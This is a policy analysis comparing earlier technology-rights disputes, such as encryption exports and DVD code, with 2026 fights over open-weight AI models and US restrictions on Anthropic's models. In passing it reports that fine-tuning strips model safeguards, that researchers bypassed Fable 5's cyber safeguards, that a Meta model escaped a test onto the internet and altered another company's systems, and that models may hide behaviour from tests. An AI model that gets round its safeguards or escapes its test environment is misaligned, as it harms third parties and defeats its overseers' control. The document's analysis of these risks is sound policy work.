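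The bird flu papers do not fit the condition, because no industry stood to profit from their publication. TikTok is a harder case because the company had an enormous business to protect and still lost. But export controls hurt every American firm that sold software abroad, whereas the TikTok law hurt one company whose business others could buy. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX took a combined 45 per cent of TikTok's American business.

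The condition therefore fits better if the interest has to extend across an industry. This change was made to fit the TikTok dispute, so only a new dispute can test the revised condition.

### A restriction that would not work anyway

Encryption exports are again the best example, this time of controls that were already losing their effect. By 1999 foreign companies were selling hundreds of encryption products. Diffie and Landau add that open-source software weakened the controls further, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an operating system exported from the United States without it far more easily when they had the source code.

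The rights argument lost in the DVD case even though the software was already widely available. DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, came from Norway, and hundreds of websites were offering it by the time Judge Lewis Kaplan heard the film studios' lawsuit in 2000. He still banned Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, from posting it, reasoning that a defendant should not be excused because many other people were breaking the same law.

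Kaplan's ruling suggests that the futility of a restriction matters mainly to people who are free to consider it. Diffie and Landau point out that even munitions export law made no allowance for whether refusing a licence would keep the item from the buyer. Officials could consider foreign products when they rewrote the encryption rules, but they did not have to when they refused a licence.

A restriction that people can get around can also achieve part of its purpose. Defense Distributed resumed publishing its gun files in 2020, but according to the Third Circuit it screens out people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. Anyone determined to get the files can probably still find a copy, but New Jersey's law has changed what their best-known publisher does.

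### A target that is expression

The disputes over the bird flu papers and pathogen funding are the best comparison here, because scientists could claim the same freedom for similar experiments in both. That claim protected a finished paper much better than a grant application.

Diffie and Landau write that the US government could not control publication, so it used export rules to control products. In the 1990s, MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government did not object, although it had investigated the program's author over electronic copies.

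Two more cases do not fit the condition that the restricted item must count as speech. The Commerce Department allowed the export of finished commercial encryption products, though no judge had called them speech. In the Dutch proceedings over Fouchier's paper, officials required a licence to send the paper abroad, and the requirement survived even though a paper is plainly expression.

In all four of the rights side's defeats, the government had chosen to regulate something other than plain expression, namely money, working programs, gun designs or a company's ownership. Officials who expect to lose a fight over publication can regulate something else, so this pattern may be more useful for predicting the next rule than for predicting who will win a dispute over the present one.

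### No mass-casualty harm that the decider accepts

Pathogen funding fits this condition best. After Covid, the officials in charge believed that laboratory work could start a pandemic, and appeals to scientific freedom did little to change their policy. The bird flu papers fit as well, because most of the advisory board saw no near-term danger in them, though six members who had read the same papers dissented. The condition depends on what decision-makers believe about the risk, which may differ from the actual risk.

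Encryption exports come closest to being an exception to this pattern, because the government lifted most of the controls although Attorney General Reno expected terrorists to benefit. Two years later, after the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for controls on encryption. Diffie and Landau report that neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. There was no evidence that encryption had helped the attackers. Officials seem to treat a tool that might help a terrorist hide differently from instructions for making a weapon.

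In the nine disputes, the rights side never won once the deciders accepted that the restricted item could itself cause mass deaths and that the rule would help prevent them. Judge Warren stopped *The Progressive* from printing its hydrogen bomb article for these reasons. The finding is weak, because only two of the nine disputes directly raised the possibility of mass deaths. The rights side could also lose when that possibility was not raised, as Corley did against the film studios, which feared only copying.

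### A claim that blocks a rule

People who disagree about what a law should say can still agree to reject it, as they did in the European patent dispute. In 2003 opponents tried to write limits on patents into the directive, and the national governments undid most of that work. In 2005 the opponents needed only a rejection, and they got it. European Parliament's *Patent law* (2005) reports that Michel Rocard, who was guiding the directive, said before the vote that Parliament was split fifty-fifty and that every political group preferred rejection to the risk of a text it could not accept.

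Stallman's licence is an exception to the condition, because it requires distributors to hand over source code and courts have enforced that requirement. Copyright gave him the power to impose it. Scientists who wanted grants were also demanding something, but they had no comparable power.

TikTok, Corley and Defense Distributed all lost challenges to laws that legislatures had already passed. The opponents of Clipper, software patents and redaction of the bird flu papers acted before any binding rule existed. The encryption export dispute is the only one in the table in which the rights side overcame an established restriction, and that took most of a decade. Baumgartner and colleagues likewise found that defenders of existing policy usually win in Washington.

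### Why nine disputes prove little

Six conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and nine disputes can show at most nine of those combinations. The disputes are also not independent, because later judges relied on the encryption cases when they ruled on DVD code and gun files. Most of the disputes were American, so the First Amendment affected how people argued even when they never went to court.

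Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, argues that comparisons of a few cases urgently need evidence from inside each case. Process tracing uses such evidence, including the order of events, to test explanations. Collier distinguishes four tests by whether passing is necessary, sufficient, both or neither for accepting an explanation.

| Test | What passing or failing shows | Example from encryption exports |
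|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Passing makes an explanation slightly more plausible | The White House acted four months after Bernstein's victory |
| Hoop | Failing eliminates the explanation; passing does not confirm it | If the lawsuit alone had caused the change, officials would have freed only source code, but they freed commercial products too |
| Smoking gun | Passing confirms the explanation; failing only weakens it | An internal memo saying that officials changed the rule to avoid losing in court |
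| Doubly decisive | Passing confirms the explanation and eliminates its rivals | A complete record of the decision in which officials name one cause and dismiss the others |

The evidence about Bernstein's lawsuit includes only the first two kinds, so it remains uncertain how much the lawsuit contributed to the outcome.

*Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, a conference paper on case studies, lists "confessions" alongside smoking guns as typical evidence. Hamre's remark that the Defense Department had insisted on licences for sales to governments is a good example of a confession. Others are harder to use. Rocard had told Parliament that the groups were avoiding a risky vote, but Computerworld New Zealand's *European Parliament rejects patent law proposal* reports that he also said the vote was about the "free circulation of ideas" and resentment of the Commission. FFII's *European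 Parliament says No to software patents* (2005) blamed the Commission's refusal to restart the legislative process. These explanations can all be true, since different members may have had different reasons.

Collier's 2019 addendum to the article, drawing on the political scientist Sherry Zaks, adds that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. Diffie and Landau explain the end of the export controls by the growth of the internet, open-source software, the risk of losing in court and the military's wish to buy commercial products. If two of these would each have been enough, removing either one alone would have changed nothing. Someone who asked only whether the controls would have ended without the rights argument might answer yes and wrongly conclude that it had no force. Arguments that combined rights and consequences cause the same difficulty, because their audiences heard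 both parts.

The choice of disputes probably favours the rights side as well. Clipper is famous partly because its opponents won. In 1994, the year the chip's main flaw became public, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap. Privacy advocates fought it too, and Diffie and Landau call the law a major victory for the government. Kehl and colleagues emphasize that the advocates kept one protection, which is that phone companies do not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless they supplied the encryption and hold the key. Far fewer people remember this dispute, and a table that included more like it would show more defeats and partial wins.

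### What each condition predicts

The evidence is strongest for the conditions about mass-casualty harm and blocking a rule early, and weakest for the condition about restrictions that would not work. The predictions below are about new technology disputes.

| Condition | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | If people can sue over a constitutional right, officials will narrow or withdraw a vulnerable rule before a final judgment. Judges will stop an agency that exceeds its powers more readily than they will strike down a specific act of Congress | Judges strike down a specific security law that Congress passed after gathering evidence |
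| Commercial interest | Officials will loosen the rule first for the customers who matter most to industry. One company fighting alone will do worse than a whole industry | Officials free hobbyists and researchers before paying customers |
| Futility | Agencies and legislatures will loosen a rule when buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere. Judges will give this less weight | Officials keep a strict rule for years after equivalents become common |
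| Expression | Governments will leave papers alone and restrict products, access, funding or materials | A licence requirement for scientific papers survives in an American court |
| Mass-casualty harm | A rights argument will fail once the deciders accept that the item could cause mass deaths and that the rule would help prevent them | Deciders accept both points and still give way because of the right |
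| Blocking | Campaigns to stop a proposal will succeed more often than campaigns to repeal a law or to create a new duty | A rights campaign gets a legislature to impose a duty that the industry opposes |

These conditions can conflict. Suppose a state legislature is considering a ban on posting design files for a drone that can spray nerve agent. The opponents should benefit because drone makers object, the ban is not yet law, and similar files are available abroad. But the legislators believe the files could be used to kill thousands of people, and the files are more tools than expression. The record suggests the ban would pass, probably with an exception for articles about how such drones work.

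## Which arguments are used for and against open-weight AI models?

In Washington, both sides of the dispute over open-weight models argue mostly from consequences. Companies that oppose restrictions cite cost, competition and American influence, while people who want restrictions cite misuse and China. Rights arguments come mainly from human rights campaigners and state legislators. By December 2026 federal officials had considered restricting open-weight models but had not stopped the public from publishing or downloading them.

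### The 2025 rule and its exemption

In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and keep the option of restricting them. It also suggested anticipating risks by testing the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Closed models are usually more capable than open ones, so these tests can help officials estimate what open models will be able to do later.

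The US first imposed export controls on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, with exceptions for some allied companies. Officials warned that such models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks, and assist human rights violations such as mass surveillance. The last warning mentions rights, but it is still a consequence argument because the violations are a harm that a model might help to cause.

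Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that BIS excluded from the controls any weights a developer had published, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The licence requirement started at 10^26 training operations, but ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that this threshold would rise with each larger open release. For example, if a company published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models up to that size would no longer need a licence. The rule therefore took foreign availability into account.

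BIS wrote that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", according to the forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The word "currently" left officials free to revise that judgement if the facts changed.

Developers never had to comply. Two days before the deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export risks, reported that officials had been told not to enforce it in the meantime. The administration objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

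The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open models. It argued that start-ups could build on them without depending on one supplier, that businesses and governments could use them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and that American models could become a worldwide standard. The plan also described the decision to release a model as fundamentally the developer's own. This was its closest statement to a rights claim, but the plan did not develop the point.

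### The letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, Chinese companies were publishing many of the most popular open-weight models. Some American officials suspected them of *distilling* closed American models without permission. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In response, these officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models.

On 24 July a group of companies answered with NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signers included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla. They made five main arguments:

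- Start-ups, universities and public institutions can use advanced models without training their own or paying top prices.
- Competition between developers, hosts and applications lowers costs and spreads the gains from AI.
- Customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.
- Defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models, and outsiders can find flaws in models they can examine.
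- The United States will lead in AI only if its models spread through the whole economy.

None of the letter's arguments is a rights argument. Customer control comes closest, but the signers presented it as a business benefit, and a customer who got the same control from a closed model would have no complaint. The letter never mentions free speech, privacy or the Constitution. Mozilla, one of the signers, knew the rights argument, because it had raised the First Amendment in its 2024 comment to the Commerce Department.

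The signers relied heavily on the history of open-source software. They used Eric Raymond's argument that many people reading the code will find its faults, and left out Richard Stallman's argument that users are entitled to the code. Raymond's argument applies less well to weights than to software. Users who install a fix for a Linux bug are safe from it, but if a researcher finds that a model will help someone make a weapon and publishes a safer version, the person who wants the weapon can keep the old one. The signers admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They replied that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect.

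### Anthropic's reply

Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both sell access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the only leading AI developer to decline.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic did not want a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He had two main fears. One was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. The other was that people would use models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would not behave as intended.

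Amodei argued that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not address fears about the Chinese army or terrorists using AI. The army could use a secret model, and terrorists are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

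Amodei's main disagreement with the signers was factual. They assumed that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus while a vaccine programme would take years. He wanted models tested before release to settle the question.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so tests for its open competitors and limits on distillation could help its business. Amodei denied that this was his aim. His opposition to a ban somewhat supports his denial, since he acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

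### The House chairmen's report

In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), described the problem as dependence. In House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen gave the example of Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

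The companies the committees investigated had adopted the models for ordinary commercial reasons. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Airbnb ran the models on servers in the United States, which the committees agreed greatly reduced the risk of sending customers' data to China.

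The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Nobody in Beijing can withdraw a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, so the permanence that makes open weights risky also protects their users. The chairmen had better evidence that access to future versions could be restricted. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models. The chairmen also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

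They objected more to Chinese models than to open ones, and called for American models that companies could download and adapt. They also warned that removing Chinese models later would take years (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

| Document | Position | Main reasons | Nearest thing to a rights argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule, January 2025 | Exempt published weights | Benefits exceed risks | Mass surveillance counts as a risk |
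| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Encourage open models | Innovation, research, American influence | Developers decide whether to release |
| Industry letter, July 2026 | Avoid premature restrictions | Access, competition, control, security | Customers control their data |
| Anthropic's reply, July 2026 | No ban; test all capable models | Misuse, power of authoritarian states | Repression counts as a harm |
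| House chairmen, November 2026 | Build American alternatives | Dependence, cyberattacks, hidden behaviour | None among the five findings |

### The rights case for private models

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes a case closer to a rights argument in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, her questions go to a company's servers, where a spy could steal them or a government could demand them. If she runs a downloaded model on her own laptop, nobody else has a record. Many people under authoritarian governments also lack the bank card needed for a subscription.

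Gladstein writes mostly about what activists can achieve with these tools, so someone could answer him by offering activists another tool that works as well. A stronger argument for open weights starts from a right to think and write without a supervisor. People now do a good deal of their thinking and writing with AI. If a ban on private models left only those on companies' servers, people would have to let someone else watch in order to use an ordinary tool for thought, even if the companies never misused what they saw. Bernstein's objection to the encryption licence was similar. Whether American courts would accept this argument for AI models depends partly on whether weights are speech, which is unsettled.

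One objection is that the right protects access to an adequate private model, not to the most capable one. A rule that covered only models able to help someone make a pandemic virus would leave the dissident many other models. But Gladstein says that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak to act as the personal assistants activists need. If the models that can do this work can also help with weapons, the rule would take away the assistant she wants. The argument therefore depends more on how far the two abilities can be separated than on any general principle about openness.

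Another objection is that private use may not require downloadable weights, because some servers have hardware designed to stop even their owner from reading what customers send. A dissident using such a server would still have to trust that the hardware works and that the company will not close her account.

It is also unclear against whom the right is held. If the US government stopped an American company from publishing weights, an Iranian in Tehran could not easily bring a First Amendment case, and the US government would not be the one reading that person's messages. An American journalist protecting a source would have a more direct complaint.

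Gladstein overstates the opposition when he asks why the top American AI companies are opposing open weights. Google and OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights, and Anthropic rejected a ban.

### Right-to-compute laws

Montana legislators turned a rights argument into law in April 2025. The Right to Compute Act requires state and local governments to show that any restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny. The legislators based it on the rights to property and free expression.

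Montana's Right to Compute Act defines computing resources broadly, so it probably protects a resident who runs a downloaded model at home. It lists some acceptable reasons for restrictions, including preventing fraud and harm from deepfakes. It also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a risk management plan.

Montana's law does not bind Congress or federal agencies, which set export controls. It also does not bind private companies, so a website can refuse to host a model and a cloud provider can refuse to run it. No state had banned open-weight models when Montana passed the law, and its main effect is to make future state and local restrictions harder to defend. The legislature can repeal it. Legislators in other states have introduced similar bills.

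### The case for restricting dangerous weights

The risk argument is strongest when it combines several facts about open weights, one of which is that a release cannot be undone. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can change the model, shut it down or block a customer. If it has published the weights, it cannot change or delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

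Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can reverse this by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model a little more on new examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026), an academic paper with the same title as the forum post, cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. The House chairmen put the cost for a powerful Chinese model at a few thousand dollars. NTIA's *Public Safety* (2024) had already concluded that the protections used on closed models do not reliably work on open ones.

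Closed models can have the same weakness if customers are allowed to fine-tune them. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model for less than 20 cents, using OpenAI's own service. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, OpenAI could watch for such attempts and stop them.

Open models catch up with closed ones quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In testimony to the House, Mahmood (2026) cited Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that Chinese models had been an average of 7 months behind the American frontier since 2023. The gap may be smaller for cyberattacks. The House chairmen wrote that an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build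 complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

These estimates suggest that a closed developer's caution gives society less than a year to prepare. That may be enough time to fix software flaws but not to develop and distribute a vaccine, so biology is the most serious part of the risk argument against open weights.

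The evidence about biology is less direct. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. This shows that the refusals were gone, but not that the instructions were correct, that a novice could follow them, or that they went beyond what a library would provide.

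### How much risk does one release add?

*Marginal risk* is the extra risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model that can write working attacks on hospital computers, and that 100 criminal groups would use it. If nothing comparable is available, publication gives all 100 groups an ability they lacked. If 90 of them already use a similar Chinese model, publication gives that ability to only 10 more groups, though the other 90 may gain some advantage from a better model. In the second case, counting the attacks of all 100 groups would greatly overstate the risk of publishing.

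Judging each open-weight release only by the risk it adds to earlier releases can excuse too much. Suppose ten companies publish models one after another, and each raises the number of successful attacks by 5 per cent. Each company can truthfully say that its own release added little, but together they have raised the number by 63 per cent. A government that judged every release this way would never have a good reason to object.

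A fair comparison also needs to consider who already has a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models each group as obtaining a comparable tool at a yearly rate λ, by stealing it, copying it, or downloading a foreign one. The chance that a group still has nothing comparable after *t* years is then e^(−λt), which is also the share of the AI model's usefulness that publication adds for that group at that point.

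| Assumptions, after one year | Gain to skilled attackers | Gain to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes a little faster (0.95 against 0.70 a year) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster (1.5 against 0.2) | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers faster (2 against 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to them | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The first row uses Commey's illustrative rates and assumes that the model is equally useful to both groups. The result supports the industry signers, because withholding the model delays a small hospital more than a foreign intelligence agency. The agency can usually get a capable model anyway, while the hospital may have to wait for a free one. The second and third rows show how easily this result changes.

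Commey also includes opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money and would probably never find a substitute, so publication gives them almost the whole benefit of the model. Removable safeguards might stop these attackers in particular, since some will not bother to remove the safeguards.

Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions: keeping the model on the developer's servers (controlled access), giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with minimal restrictions. Publication with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of combinations, a head start in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimally restricted publication in 7 per cent. With a wider range of assumptions, publication with safeguards came out best in 33 per cent and controlled access in 32 per cent. Commey warns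 that these shares are not probabilities. They depend on which assumptions an analyst considers reasonable, and Commey's model takes the cost of a catastrophe as given.

The results are more useful for testing particular claims. For example, a head start for defenders works only if they act before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average to deploy protection and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, and a longer one succeeds hardly more often. A developer who promises early access should therefore have to show how quickly defenders can use it.

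### Would a restriction work?

Opponents of restrictions on open weights argue, as in the encryption dispute, that restrictions would be futile because copies of a model spread around the world in minutes. Gomes adds that restrictions would hurt poorer countries most. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a small downloaded model may be the only one that people can run under their own control. If they cannot get it legally, they may turn to smuggled chips or unsupervised providers.

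Gomes would instead build safeguards into the chips, which could verify what kind of work they were doing. This might make open publication less risky, but the dissident would again be supervised if her laptop's chip had to report on her. Gomes recognises that any such scheme would have to protect civil liberties.

MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, thinks the argument that a ban would be futile would also count against banning guns and child sexual abuse images, which governments do even though some criminals still get them. Most people download models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach those companies. A ban would push a dangerous model into places that ordinary users avoid. He accepts that a US ban would not reach foreign servers without cooperation from other governments, particularly China's.

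Both sides are probably right about different users. A ban on open weights could keep a dangerous model away from many opportunistic attackers, but it would do little to stop a foreign government. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on which of these groups could do more harm with the model.

### What officials adopted, and who campaigned

Park, writing for the trade site Forkast, reports that officials briefed AI companies on a voluntary federal testing programme on 4 August 2026. Developers of the most capable closed models would wait up to 30 days for a review. Open-weight models were exempt. MacCarthy calls the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refused might face export controls.

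| Measure | Supporters | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for closed weights | Biden administration | Dropped in May 2025 |
| Restrictions on Chinese open models | Some Trump administration officials | No general ban adopted |
| Federal testing before release | Trump administration | Voluntary; open weights apparently exempt |
| Mandatory testing of all capable models, open and closed | Anthropic, MacCarthy | Would need new legislation |
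| American alternatives to Chinese open models | House chairmen | Recommended in November 2026 |
| Right to compute | Montana legislators | State law since 2025 |

MacCarthy thinks the exemption resulted partly from a successful campaign by NVIDIA and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Axios credits NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading the industry letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies signed it. None of the three says how much the campaign cost or who paid for it, but several of the companies had obvious reasons to support it. NVIDIA sells the chips that run downloaded models, and Gladstein writes that it has also acquired Hugging Face. Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers that customers can use to run the models.

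The campaign probably mattered, but the White House had encouraged open models a year earlier, so the companies were defending existing policy with at least some official support. Baumgartner and colleagues found these two advantages the most useful to lobbyists. Officials could also see that Chinese developers would keep publishing weights whatever American companies did. The signers made no rights arguments, so such arguments can have contributed little to the letter's effect.

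The companies have kept to economic arguments since then. They want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed giving AI companies this protection if they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. On 2 December Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was defending open models partly because they lower costs.

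MacCarthy objects to the exemption, arguing that publication does not make a model safer. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the August exemption, it could do so without the federal review that a closed model of the same ability would face.

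## What decided the US government's 2026 actions against Anthropic?

In 2026 the federal government restricted Anthropic's closed models but not open-weight models. The Pentagon tried to cut the company off from government work in February and March, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models in June. A judge in San Francisco blocked most of the Pentagon's measures because she found that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticizing them. But an appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower measure. The June restrictions ended after 18 days of negotiation, during which Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised officials early access to future models.

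### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 went only to a few organizations that use it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon's urgent report prompted a hurried response inside the White House.

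On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing them, lost access too.

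The government did not publish its reasons. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused their request to fix it or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including a small Anthropic model, could reproduce the single working attack in Amazon's report. This is an argument about marginal risk. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but anyone with access to the same models and Amazon's report could check it.

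### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence, without a published rule. Officials had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

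Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons, so the second ground fits it badly.

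It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer types a question and reads the answer. For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the *deemed export* rule, which works in four steps:

1. The item must be source code or "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product.
2. Someone must release it to a foreign person in the United States, meaning someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.
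3. The law then treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, although nothing has crossed a border.
4. If an export to that country needs a licence, so does the release.

Suppose a Canadian engineer works in Seattle. If Anthropic gives her a copy of Fable 5's weights, it has probably released technology to her, and the law treats that release as a shipment to Canada. If she uses Fable 5 through a website, the weights stay on a server and she sees only answers. The case for requiring a licence then fails, unless reading answers counts as a release of the model. If she lives in Toronto, the government faces a similar difficulty, because it has to show that using the model from there amounts to sending it abroad.

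The Commerce Department's past statements favour Anthropic's customers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access. This suggests that members thought the department lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has.

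The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software: a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed export rule still does not cover object code. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That theory might justify controls on dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

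### Objections to the letter

EFF made the rights argument, as it had over encryption exports in the 1990s. It wrote that freedom of expression requires access to tools like these, and that officials can easily abuse export controls that have no clear standards. It also argued that the models were not uniquely dangerous and that the government had not restricted comparable ones. EFF accepted that real dangers might justify limited rules, so it was claiming a right that strong enough evidence could override.

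Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada who could not do their jobs without the models. Legion called the harm to its business "existential". Its legal case mainly concerned the limits of official power. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the export control and emergency powers laws. It also argued that the models' output counts as "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from emergency economic sanctions. This comes close to a speech claim, because Congress made that exemption to protect the exchange of ideas.

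Cybersecurity experts and executives made a consequence argument in an open letter. According to EFF's summary, they said the controls kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers using AI almost as good could exploit them.

Anthropic objected to the order without claiming a right to release its models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The company argued that this order followed no such process, and that withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would halt almost all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every developer.

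### How the controls ended

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let a group of trusted American organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

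In between, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic also committed to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, put staff and computing power into joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

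A week after Legion asked the court to cancel the order, the order no longer existed. The lawsuit does not appear to have produced a ruling, so nobody knows whether the courts would treat hosted access as an export. By saying that a licence was "no longer required", the government also implied that the requirement had been valid. It could send another company the same kind of letter.

### Did commercial pressure settle it?

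The controls cost American companies money every day, and the administration had been urging banks to adopt the technology. Rozenshtein observed on 15 June that both sides wanted a quick resolution, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Lost business also best explains the order in which officials relaxed the encryption controls in the 1990s.

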